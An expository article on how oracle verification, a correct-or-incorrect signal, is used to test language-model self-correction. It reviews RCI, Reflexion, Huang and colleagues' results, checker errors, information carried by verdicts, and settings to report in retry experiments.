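# Oracle verification in tests of language model self-correction

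## What self-correction is and which abilities it combines

In research on language models, self-correction is a model's revision of its own earlier answer to the same question. A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. After the model answers a question, a user or a script can show it the question and its answer, ask it to check the work, and collect a second attempt. The first answer becomes part of the text that the second one follows, but the model itself does not change.

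*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides the usual self-correction procedure into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Some systems skip the feedback and ask for a revision directly. The survey excludes methods that draw many answers and keep the most common one, because they never revise anything. It includes systems that get feedback from a web search, a code interpreter or another model, although their final answers reflect that outside help as well as the original model.

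These stages describe what a system does, but not which abilities the model needs to reach a better answer. A small example shows those abilities more clearly.

### Three abilities in one arithmetic problem

A baker fills 4 trays with 13 rolls each, sells 28 rolls, and divides the rest equally between 2 baskets. How many rolls go into each basket? Models commonly write out a chain of reasoning steps before the final answer, and one might write:

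1. 4 × 13 = 52 rolls in total.
2. 52 − 28 = 34 rolls left.
3. 34 ÷ 2 = 17 rolls in each basket.

The right answer is 12. The slip is in step 2, where the model forgot to borrow a ten: 52 − 28 is 24.

To repair this, the model must first judge that 17 is wrong. This is error detection, which some researchers call verification. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, formally defines the task as predicting whether a solution S to a problem P is correct. Here the model can check the answer by working backwards. Two baskets of 17 make 34, and adding the 28 sold rolls gives 62, but the baker had only 52. So 17 cannot be right, though the check does not show which step went wrong. The model must also recognize correct answers, because a model that calls every answer wrong will catch every error but put every right answer at risk.

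Error localization is finding the first wrong step in an incorrect solution. If step 2 gives a wrong number, step 3 can divide that number correctly and still get a wrong result. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected model-written solutions and told their annotators to stop at the first wrong step, because a later deduction can be logical and still depend on an earlier mistake.

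Error correction is producing a right answer after a wrong one. Once the model has singled out step 2, this means computing 24 and carrying it through to 12. Li's formal version asks for a new solution whose final answer matches the reference answer, given P, S and, optionally, the number of the wrong step. The number matters because without it, the model has to find the wrong step itself or start over.

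Dividing self-correction into detection, localization and correction assumes that the answer has steps. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) chose factual questions, which the model answers without writing out any reasoning, so that it would have no trace to revisit. Self-correction then involves only detection and correction.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one in the first place. Part of the explanation is that checking an answer can involve a different calculation from finding it. Working backwards through the baker's story takes a multiplication and an addition, and does not repeat the subtraction that went wrong. Kumaran and colleagues make a related point using a theory from decision neuroscience. If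 a model always picks its most likely answer, and the signal behind that choice is also its only measure of confidence, the chosen answer always scores highest and the model has no grounds for rejecting it. To notice an error, the model needs another evaluation that is at least partly independent of the one that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to a person who cannot recall a fact but can still recognise a wrong answer.

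Psychologists make the same distinction in people, between monitoring an error and repairing it. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes error monitoring as processing that continues after a decision, when further evidence can expose the mistake. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* (Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda, 2026) separates monitoring from control in an experiment where volunteers pick the larger of two circles, rate their confidence, then see the same circles again and choose once more. The confidence rating measures monitoring, and a change of choice measures control. For speech, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) argues that a theory should explain how speakers both notice and correct their errors.

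### What an unchanged score hides

Suppose the model gets a chance to revise its 17, and the experimenter records only whether the final answer is right.

The model may reread its three steps, find them plausible and return 17, in which case detection failed. Or it may run the backwards check, see that the rolls do not add up, and blame step 3. It then redoes 34 ÷ 2 and gets 17 again, because the bad subtraction is still in place. Here detection worked but localization failed. (Blaming step 1 would have done less harm, since the model would then have redone the subtraction too.) Or it may reject step 2, recompute 52 − 28 as 26, and finish with 13, in which case only the correction failed. All three attempts get the same score, because the answer is wrong both before and after.

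A little notation shows how the abilities combine. For answers that start out wrong, let

- d be the probability that the model judges the answer wrong;
- f be the probability that it then goes back far enough to discard the first wrong step;
- c be the probability that it reaches the right answer from there;
- e be the probability that it reaches the right answer with the wrong step still in place.

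If the model revises only the answers it judges wrong, the share of wrong answers that end up right, the recovery rate, is

R = d × [f × c + (1 − f) × e].

A hypothetical model that detects 20% of its errors and corrects 60% of those it detects recovers 12% of its wrong answers. So does a model that detects 60% and corrects 20% of those. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish the two, although they need quite different improvements. A perfect checker could raise the first model's recovery rate to 60%, but the second's only to 20%.

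That projection assumes that the errors a model misses are as easy for it to repair as the ones it detects. This may well be false, because a model may tend to detect the errors it can fix. A perfect checker would then flag harder errors too, and the model's repair rate would fall below 60%.

The formula also leaves out cases where the model changes a right answer to a wrong one, for example by replacing the correct 12 with 17. If a model corrects ten wrong answers on a test and makes ten right ones wrong, its accuracy stays the same, even though it has changed twenty answers.

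### What an oracle supplies

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model relies only on its own capabilities, with no outside information about whether or where its answer is wrong. The model has to detect an error, locate it and correct it, and a poor result could come from a failure at any of these steps.

An oracle takes over one of those jobs. It is a checker with access to the right answer, or to a reliable test of it, and the experimenter treats its verdicts as true. In oracle verification, the oracle indicates whether an answer is correct, but not where the error is or what the answer should be. For the baker's problem, it compares 17 with 12 and reports only "incorrect". *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses such a signal and describes it as exactly one bit of information per question.

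So the oracle handles detection for both right and wrong answers. If it accepts 12, the model has no reason to change that answer. The model must still do the localization and correction. In the notation above, d becomes 1 and the recovery rate becomes f × c + (1 − f) × e. A low recovery rate can still occur because the model cannot find the faulty step, or because it finds the step but cannot redo it.

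Researchers often say that oracle verification isolates correction. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) specify that the model learns when its answer is wrong but not where the error occurred, and say that this "isolates correction capability from verification noise". The claim holds if "correction" covers everything after the verdict, including the search for the error, but not if it means only fixing an error that has already been found. Their own method treats these as separate steps, asking the model to locate the faulty step before rewriting anything. A correct-or-incorrect signal isolates correction in the narrower sense only when an answer has no steps, as with Kumaran and colleagues' factual questions.

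The verdict applies only to the final answer, and as Tyen and colleagues point out, a solution can contain a logical mistake and still reach the right result. If the model had written 34 ÷ 2 = 12 in step 3, this second error would have cancelled the first, and the oracle would have accepted the solution. The verdict also reveals something about the correct answer. Learning that 17 is wrong barely narrows down an open arithmetic question, but ruling out one option on a two-option question leaves only the correct one.

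Kamoi and colleagues class methods that use ground-truth answers as unrealistic because real applications do not have them. Huang and colleagues similarly object that someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Both are right about deployment, and accuracy measured with an oracle does not predict how a model will perform without one. The objection has less force when the oracle serves as an experimental control. The experimenter then fixes error detection at a known level to see how the model handles the rest of the self-correction task. Early self-correction studies, however, used correctness labels without treating them as a control.

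### Four amounts of information

Oracle verification is one point on a scale. An experimenter can tell the model less than this, or a good deal more.

| Condition | What the model receives after answering 17 | What the signal supplies | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal (intrinsic self-correction) | A request to check an answer that may be right or wrong | Nothing | Detect, localize, correct |
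| Correct-or-incorrect signal (oracle verification) | "Your answer is incorrect." | Detection | Localize, correct |
| Error location | "The first wrong step is step 2." | Detection and localization | Correct |
| Full explanation | "Step 2 is wrong: you forgot to borrow a ten when subtracting 28 from 52." | Detection, localization and part of the correction | Apply the advice and finish the solution |

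The no-signal condition depends on neutral wording. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues tell the model to assume its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". A request to find the mistake in step-by-step work would suggest that there is one, making the experiment more like the condition in the next row.

An experimenter who supplies the error location can name the faulty step and leave the whole solution in view, or cut the solution off just before the error and have the model continue from there. With the baker's problem, the second method would show the model only "4 × 13 = 52" and have it write the rest from scratch. Samanta and colleagues observe that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model used to write its first answer. Success with the second method is therefore evidence of ordinary problem-solving, but little evidence that the model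 can work with a record of its own mistake.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests feedback ranging from "The answer is wrong!" to a full explanation. The explanations come from a model that sees the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a complete solution. This model explains which step failed and how to proceed. A filter masks the final answer if it appears in the explanation, but leaves intermediate results visible. An explanation for the baker's problem could therefore state that 52 − 28 is 24, leaving the model being tested only a division by two. Such a test measures how well a model uses advice more than whether it could have corrected the error unaided.

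Published papers label these conditions inconsistently, and "oracle" is the most confusing label. In a self-correction experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is told that its answer is incorrect in the "baseline" condition, which is oracle verification in the sense above. In the "oracle" condition, it is given the true location of the error. Tyen and colleagues also use "oracle" for location information. Li's "with hint" condition looks like the third row of the table, but its hints come from models asked to locate the errors themselves, so a hint may point to the wrong step. The safest way to tell which condition a published figure belongs to is to find the exact message the model received and check who or what produced that message.

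## How correctness labels entered self-correction studies

In 2023 several papers reported that language models could improve their own answers to reasoning questions. In some of these experiments, a script used the answer key to choose which answers the model would revise. A correctness label records whether a single answer is right according to the key. Kim, Baldi and McAleer, whose method comes first below, wrote that they followed earlier work in using labels this way. They cited, among others, *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022), which splits a text generator into one module that drafts and another that corrects. *Self-Refine* (2023) also credits the 2022 paper for a variant called "oracle feedback", in which the model revises an answer only if it is wrong. That variant improved GPT-3's results in mathematics by 4.8% and GPT-4's by 0.7%. *Self-Refine* reports it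 in an appendix, but other papers included scores obtained with correctness labels in their main results.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Researchers still use the method and still make the same arguments about it.

### RCI: a label the model never saw

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). The model answers a question and then receives the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." After writing a critique, it receives a second prompt to improve the answer using the critique.

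One study tested self-correction with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions. A script compared each answer with the answer key and stopped when they matched or after two rounds of correction. The script never told the model whether its answer was right, but it asked for a critique only after a wrong answer, so there was always an error to find.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43% with correctness labels. Without labels, the model revised right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy fell to 72.83%. On CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question, accuracy rose from 64.56% to 68.11% with labels and fell to 46.06% without them. The biggest gain with labels, 13 points, was on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions leave only one option after a wrong answer. Without labels, the StrategyQA score hardly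 changed.

Kim and colleagues disclose the stopping rule in their main text, where they warn that without it the model tends to criticise correct answers, and they list the lower scores in an appendix. But in the caption of their main results table, they credit RCI with increasing the models' reasoning capability on all eight benchmarks and don't mention the correctness label, so anyone who read only the table would think the models had improved without it.

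For the computer tasks of the paper's title, by contrast, Kim and colleagues describe using the benchmark's success signal only for scoring. The model operated simulated web pages, for example to forward an email. It criticised and revised its plan once, whatever the plan's quality, and then adapted each action to the page. If an action was not in a form the software could execute, the model received a message pointing out the mismatch and rewrote the action, up to three times.

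### Reflexion: a different judge for each task

After each failed attempt, the model in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and could read it during the next attempt. The definition of failure depended on the task.

For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a script checked whether the answer exactly matched the reference. If not, the model received the message "Answer is INCORRECT", wrote its note and tried again, until it succeeded or had failed three times in a row. This is oracle verification as defined above. When GPT-4 was also given the relevant passages, its accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80%. Shinn and colleagues also had the model retry failed questions without notes, and none of those retries succeeded. This suggests the notes made a difference, although the test was small.

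An exchange in their appendix shows how telling a model that its answer is wrong can reveal the right one. The model is asked which musician has been in more bands, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty. It picks Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On its second attempt it counts seven bands for each man, yet concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct.

ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, has no answer key and signals only when a task is complete. Shinn and colleagues detected failure using either a language model's judgement or a simple rule, which triggered a new attempt if the model kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials.

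For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its program against them and saw the results. Only the final score used the benchmark's hidden tests. The results from these self-written tests could be wrong, which sometimes affected the score. On the Python problems of the MBPP benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were faulty, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 achieved in one attempt. On the HumanEval benchmark, 1.4% of the programs that passed were faulty, and Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

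| Experiment | Who or what judged the attempt | What the model saw before revising | What ended the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI, reasoning questions | Answer key | A request to find problems, with no verdict | A match with the key, or two loops |
| RCI, computer tasks | A format check, for actions only | A request to criticise its plan; for actions, any format error | One pass for the plan; an executable action or three tries |
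| Reflexion, HotpotQA | Exact match with the reference answer | "Answer is INCORRECT" and its own notes | A match, or three failures in a row |
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | A simple rule or a language model | Its own notes on failed attempts | Completion of the task, or the end of the trials |
| Reflexion, programming | Tests written by the model | Test results and its own notes | A pass on its own tests, or the limit on attempts |

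Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests that checked each program. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and notes, and 52% with notes alone. Their explanation is that GPT-4 could not identify programs that were already correct, so it kept editing them and introduced errors.

### The same loop with and without labels

Huang and colleagues centred their paper, published in October 2023 and revised in March 2024, on this comparison. They followed the same steps of answer, critique and revision, with at most two rounds. In one condition, they used the labels to stop the loop once the answer was right. They also tested the model without labels, so that it had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

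GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. GPT-4 was tested on a random 200 from each to save money. Both models answered 100 HotpotQA questions from memory, without access to Wikipedia. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
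| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises with correctness labels and falls without them. Some of the changes are small. GPT-4's gain on GSM8K is four questions, and GPT-3.5's loss on HotpotQA is one question. The CommonSenseQA result for GPT-3.5 is too large to be noise.

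The stopping rule prevents the labelled scores from falling. The script accepts a right answer as soon as the model gives one, so the model has no chance to change it. Only wrong answers go back for revision, and at worst they stay wrong. A model that corrects one wrong answer in a hundred would therefore show a gain, even if it would ruin half of its right answers when asked to review them.

Without labels, the model can also change answers that were already right. GPT-3.5 began with about 925 right answers on CommonSenseQA and had about 510 after two rounds. So at least 415 right answers became wrong, and more if the model corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, the model kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When a change affected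 correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

When Huang and colleagues removed the labels, they mostly kept the RCI wording for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these two tests. That wording asks the model to find problems, and without labels the model also received it after correct answers. The request wrongly implied that those answers were faulty, which could explain part of the loss.

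Further experiments by Huang and colleagues show that the wording cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. They gave two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2, a neutral request that allowed for the answer being right. After one round, Llama-2 still fell from 64.0% to 37.5% on CommonSenseQA, while GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 84.0% to 81.5%. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo simply to verify its answer and explain, it finished two rounds half a point down on each test, or one question in 200. Accuracy still fell, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the model and the wording. The model's release mattered too. In the first version of their paper, they mention avoiding an earlier release of GPT-3.5 because it almost always judged its first answer correct.

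### A claim about deployment, or a control

GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when it corrected itself with correctness labels, but fell slightly without them. People who ask the model to check its work don't have these labels, so the rise is misleading as evidence that they will get better answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the key to successful self-correction is preventing a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which the labels do for it.

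A programmer with a good set of tests has something close to a correctness label and can run the self-correction loop in practice. The first version of the paper acknowledges this exception and adds that labels may also be useful to someone who knows the answer but wants to understand the reasoning behind it. The revised version keeps only the point about code.

If the correctness label is treated as a declared control, the 8.4-point gain shows that GPT-3.5 repaired some of its errors when a checker identified them. This result is only a starting point, because the first version of the paper found that random guessing under the same stopping rule could rival the models on CommonSenseQA.

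In June 2024 Kamoi and colleagues tried to bring order to such claims by separating three questions that earlier papers had run together:

1. Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own abilities?
2. Can it do so with outside information, such as a web search or a code interpreter?
3. Is the final answer better than other methods would produce?

The first two require a "best-possible initial response", meaning a first answer produced with every resource that the correction stage can use. Otherwise the revision may only fix problems that a more careful first attempt would have avoided. Huang and colleagues had found an example in *Self-Refine*, where the task was to write text containing all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. With that prompt, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%.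 When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, initial coverage was 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

The third question needs a different comparison. Revision takes extra calls to the model, so Kamoi and colleagues ask that it be compared with strong methods that use a similar amount of computation, such as generating several answers and choosing the most common one.

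On labels they are strict. They state that methods using the right answer cannot settle any of the three questions, and make avoiding such methods a requirement in their checklist. They do distinguish RCI, where the label is a stop condition, from Reflexion on HotpotQA, where it is feedback to the model. (Their tables list the RCI experiment under "Computer Tasks", but the section they cite is the one on reasoning questions.)

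The rule is sound for their three questions, but a control addresses a fourth: given that an answer is wrong, can the model produce a right one? The survey's main conclusion depends partly on this. Kamoi and colleagues hold that models can refine their answers when feedback is reliable, and that the bottleneck is generating the feedback. Much of their evidence comes from tools like code interpreters, which return error messages as well as a pass or fail. How well a model does when it learns only that it failed is a separate question, which correctness labels can test directly.

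Some later studies state the oracle condition in the prompt. Samanta and colleagues tell the model that its final answer is incorrect and that at least one part of the solution must therefore contain an error. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) prints one prompt for use with the oracle, which says "There is an error in the solution above", and one for use without it, which says "There might be an error". The prompts also differ in that only the oracle version warns the model that any answer it has already given is wrong. Both attribute the error to a "lack of understanding of the question", which would be bad advice for a model that understood the question but made an arithmetic mistake.

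## Setting up a test with a correct-or-incorrect signal

To run such a test, an experimenter needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, a checker, a fixed message to send after a wrong answer, and a limit on retries. The model first answers every question once. If the checker rejects an answer, a script sends the message and collects a revision. This repeats until the checker accepts an answer or the retries run out.

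### The loop

```
for each question:
    transcript = [question]
    answer  = generate(transcript)
    verdict = oracle(answer)
    save(question, attempt 1, answer, verdict)

    if verdict is correct and the design also tests right answers:
        transcript += [answer, "Your answer is correct."]
        answer = generate(transcript)
        save(question, attempt 2, answer, oracle(answer))
        go to the next question

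    for attempt = 2 to max_attempts:
        if verdict is correct: stop
        transcript += [answer, "Your answer is incorrect."]
        answer  = generate(transcript)
        verdict = oracle(answer)
        save(question, attempt, answer, verdict)
```

For example, the model might have three attempts at the baker's problem. It answers 17, the oracle rejects the answer, and the script adds the answer and the message to the transcript. The model then answers 13, which the oracle also rejects. The run succeeds if the third answer is 12 and fails otherwise.

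The script should save every attempt, because final answers alone don't show whether most of the improvement came from the first retry. It should also save the reason each run ended. In the loop that Samanta and colleagues use, a run also stops if the oracle rejects a solution but the model finds no faulty step in it. Unless the reason is recorded, these runs would look the same as failed repairs.

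Collecting the first answers once and reusing them in every condition prevents one condition from looking better because it started from easier mistakes. Li and Li (2026) did this in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each problem, they used the same failed proof throughout and drew four new attempts under each version of the follow-up prompt.

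The number of wrong first answers matters more than the number of questions. GPT-4, for example, answered 95.5% of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, which left nine errors to correct, so each one moved the recovery rate by 11 points. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports error rates from 6.1% to 49.4% across six sets of answers to questions from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. An experimenter would need about 200 questions to collect 100 wrong answers at the highest of those rates, and 1,640 at the lowest.

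### Tasks and checkers

The choice of task also decides how the checker can go wrong.

| Task | What the oracle checks | How it can reject a right answer | How it can accept a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short final answer | A match with the key | Unfamiliar format, or a wrong key | Two errors cancel out |
| Multiple choice | The chosen letter | The script reads the wrong letter, or the key is wrong | A lucky choice |
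| Code | Whether the program passes a set of tests | The tests demand something the task never stated | The tests miss the fault |

For mathematics, a script must extract the final answer and check whether it equals the reference. *Auditing the Judge* compares GSM8K answers as numbers. For MATH, it standardises the notation and also accepts equal values when both answers are plain numbers. This rule misses some equivalent forms.

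Even with multiple-choice questions, the grading script has to find the letter the model chose. In pilot runs for *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Lee found that scripts reading free text often picked up an option the model had only mentioned while reasoning. Lee instead added "Final answer: (" to the end of each reply and took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability.

A model may be unable to pass a coding test that depends on details missing from the prompt. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of problems a model solves within K successive attempts, with feedback after each failure. In 15 of its 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named. A model told only that its code failed would have had to guess the name, so the researchers dropped those tasks from their main coding comparisons.

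Lean comes closest to a checker that never accepts a wrong solution. Li and Li explain that an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, given the system's definitions and axioms, whereas a faulty program can pass a finite set of tests. Their checker could still reject correct solutions. Thirty of their 167 problems used notation that the current Lean library no longer supports, so every attempt at them failed. Their one-step conclusions held without those problems.

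### What checker errors do to the result

If the answer key is wrong and the model's answer is right, the oracle rejects the right answer. The test then records a successful correction only if the model switches to the key's wrong answer, and a failed correction if the model keeps its original answer.

*KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set by examining those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. The true number may be higher, since this method misses any problem where o3 gave the same wrong answer as the key. Some of the errors are systematic. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many GSM8K keys treat percentage growth or depreciation as a fixed amount per period.

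Even when only 1% of the answer keys are wrong, the affected questions can make up a large share of the rejected answers. If a model correctly answers the 11 questions with wrong keys and makes 39 real mistakes elsewhere, the oracle rejects 50 answers, of which 22% are right. If the model then repairs 26 of its 39 mistakes, its true recovery rate is 67%, but the measured rate is 52%. For a stronger model with only 9 real mistakes, more than half of the rejected answers would be right.

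Audits of other benchmarks also find annotation errors concentrated among the answers marked wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because annotation errors are concentrated there. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 31% to 37% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images that the audit's judges called mislabeled. A retry test also selects failures, so its rejected answers need to be checked by hand even when the benchmark as a whole has fairly few annotation errors.

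Some benchmarks contain many annotation errors. *SALUS* (October 2026) estimated error rates of 37% in the November 2025 release of BIRD and 27% in Spider, two common tests of turning plain-language questions into database queries. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to expert reviews, and the experts had marked 9 of them (2.4%) as flawed.

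Rejecting answers over format can make self-correction look better or worse than it is. If a script rejects 1/2 because the answer key has 0.5, the model may rewrite the fraction as a decimal and get credit for correcting an error it never made. It may also replace its right answer with a wrong one. Similarly, if the script marks a cut-off first answer as wrong, the model can get credit for a correction just by finishing it. *Auditing the Judge* avoids this by excluding cut-off replies, along with generation errors and items without a readable reference answer. These exclusions removed 1,682 of 63,876 records.

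When the oracle accepts a wrong solution, the model gets no chance to repair it. Measured first-answer accuracy is then too high, and the errors left to repair may not be typical. Retries add to the problem because each new attempt is another chance for the model to reach the right number through bad reasoning. The experimenter can estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the accepted revisions in full.

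### Silent and stated verdicts

A test can use the oracle's verdict without showing it to the model. In the GSM8K experiment by Huang and colleagues, the script used the verdict only to decide whether to ask the model for another review. The model must still detect its own errors in this setup, so d, in the notation introduced earlier, remains the model's own detection rate. The test therefore measures how much a model gains from reviewing only its wrong answers. A low score does not show that the model is bad at correction, because it may have failed to detect its errors.

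When a follow-up message is sent only after wrong answers, its wording can hint to the model that its answer was wrong, as the request to "find problems" does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models with the message "Try Again", sent only after wrong answers. A right answer ended the exchange without comment. A model trained this way can learn that the phrase always means its answer was wrong, whereas a model without this training might take it as a request for a second opinion.

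A stated verdict, such as "The answer is wrong!" from Jiang and colleagues, removes that doubt. The coding experiments by Yen and colleagues use "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests." If the model accepts the verdict, the recovery rate measures its combined ability to locate and correct errors. This design doesn't test how the model treats its right answers, because they are never shown to it again.

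Tao and colleagues also send right answers back to the model, with the message "Your previous answer is correct. Please confirm or reconsider your answer." The test can then measure retention of right answers as well as recovery from wrong ones. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers. They changed the rest despite being told they were correct, although the invitation to "reconsider" may have prompted some of these changes. This retention rate measures how well a model follows the verdict. To learn whether the model would have kept the same answers unaided, the experimenter has to repeat the test on the same first answers without the signal.

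Telling a model that it failed can change its next attempt. Li and Li tested this on Qwen3.6-27B by adding one component to the prompt at a time. When the prompt only asked for a correct, complete proof, the model solved 45 of 167 problems with four tries at each. It solved 33 when the prompt also mentioned an earlier failed attempt, and 18 when the prompt showed that attempt. A specialised model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34, 35 and 14 of 137 problems under the same three prompts, so mentioning the failure made almost no difference to it, but showing the failed proof hurt both models. Qwen's drop from 33 to 18 came mostly from 50 problems whose failed proofs contained obsolete Lean code, which the model tended to reproduce. Most retry tests state the verdict and show the failed attempt together, so an experimenter has to vary them separately to learn which one affects the result.

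### How much a verdict reveals

A correct-or-incorrect message has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when one value is much more likely. For a model that answers a share p of questions correctly, the average information in a verdict on a first answer is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When a model is 50% accurate, a correct-or-incorrect verdict carries an average of 1 bit. At 95% accuracy, "correct" carries only 0.07 bits because it is nearly always the verdict, while "incorrect" carries 4.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The one bit that Tao and colleagues attribute to their signal is therefore an upper limit. Their five models started with accuracies of 75.0% to 94.8% on four-option mathematics questions, so the verdicts carried an average of 0.81 bits for the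 least accurate model and 0.29 bits for the most accurate.

These figures apply to an observer who knows only the model's overall accuracy. If the model's confidence already separates some wrong answers from right ones, the verdict adds less information on average.

A single rejection gives away little on an open question like the baker's problem, but on a four-option question, repeated verdicts can reveal the answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about the question and never repeats a rejected option:

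| Attempt | Options left | Chance of getting this far | Bits in the verdict | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2 bits, the information needed to pick one of four options. With four attempts, this model would score 100% without solving any of the questions.

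Jiang and colleagues worried that models would solve their multiple-choice tests by elimination, but found that models often stuck to one or two options even after learning that these were wrong. A high score after several retries is still hard to interpret, since the model may have repaired its reasoning or just tried other options. Allowing only one retry limits the problem, though the score still has to beat blind guessing.

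Another option is to remove the choices and ask for a free answer, but this may change more than the amount of information. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave models the same questions in both forms and asked them to revise their answers repeatedly without an oracle. The models rarely changed an answer in either direction when they had fixed options, but they changed many of their free answers, correcting errors in the early rounds and replacing more right answers with wrong ones in later rounds.

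### Settings to fix and report

Yen and colleagues point out that a score from a retry loop is well-defined only once the feedback, tasks, checker, prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts are known. Published studies differ on most of these.

| Study | Message after a wrong answer | Limit | Temperature | Earlier work in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GSM8K | A request to find problems | 2 revisions | 1 | Answers and critiques |
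| Tao and colleagues | "Your previous answer is incorrect." | 1 revision | The same in all conditions | First answer |
| Jiang and colleagues, simplest feedback | "The answer is wrong!" | 10 rounds | 0 | All attempts and feedback |
| Yen and colleagues, coding | "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests." | 5 attempts | 0.7 in the main comparisons | All attempts and feedback |

Researchers should report whether the retry budget counts attempts or revisions, since five attempts means one first answer and four revisions. They should also report whether the model is told the limit. Yen and colleagues tell the model from the start that it is on "attempt 1 of 5" and can revise after feedback. They caution that the score after three attempts in these runs may differ from the score when the model is told it has only three.

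A tight limit on reply length can hide a model's ability to correct itself. Lee asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the reply was right. With at most 96 tokens (short pieces of text) for its response, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%. Lee used no oracle, but a model also needs room to rework the problem when an oracle marks its answer wrong.

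Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so a changed answer comes from the changed prompt, apart from small technical variations. But repeated fresh attempts are then nearly identical and useless as a comparison. At higher temperatures, an answer can change by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the whole test. Tao and colleagues average over ten runs.

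The transcript may include every earlier failed attempt, only the latest, or a summary. When Yen and colleagues replaced the full history with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but hardly changed on the coding tasks. Long runs may also drop early attempts without readers of the results knowing. In Li and Li's 64-attempt runs, the script dropped the oldest attempts once the history passed about 24,500 characters. This left Qwen with roughly its last seven attempts when the prompt also included error messages.

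Correction rates can also depend on who appears to have written the failed attempt. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how models respond to brief advice after a wrong answer. Models corrected 23.3% of wrong answers when the earlier reasoning appeared as their own turn, compared with 44.8% when the prompt quoted it as another participant's.

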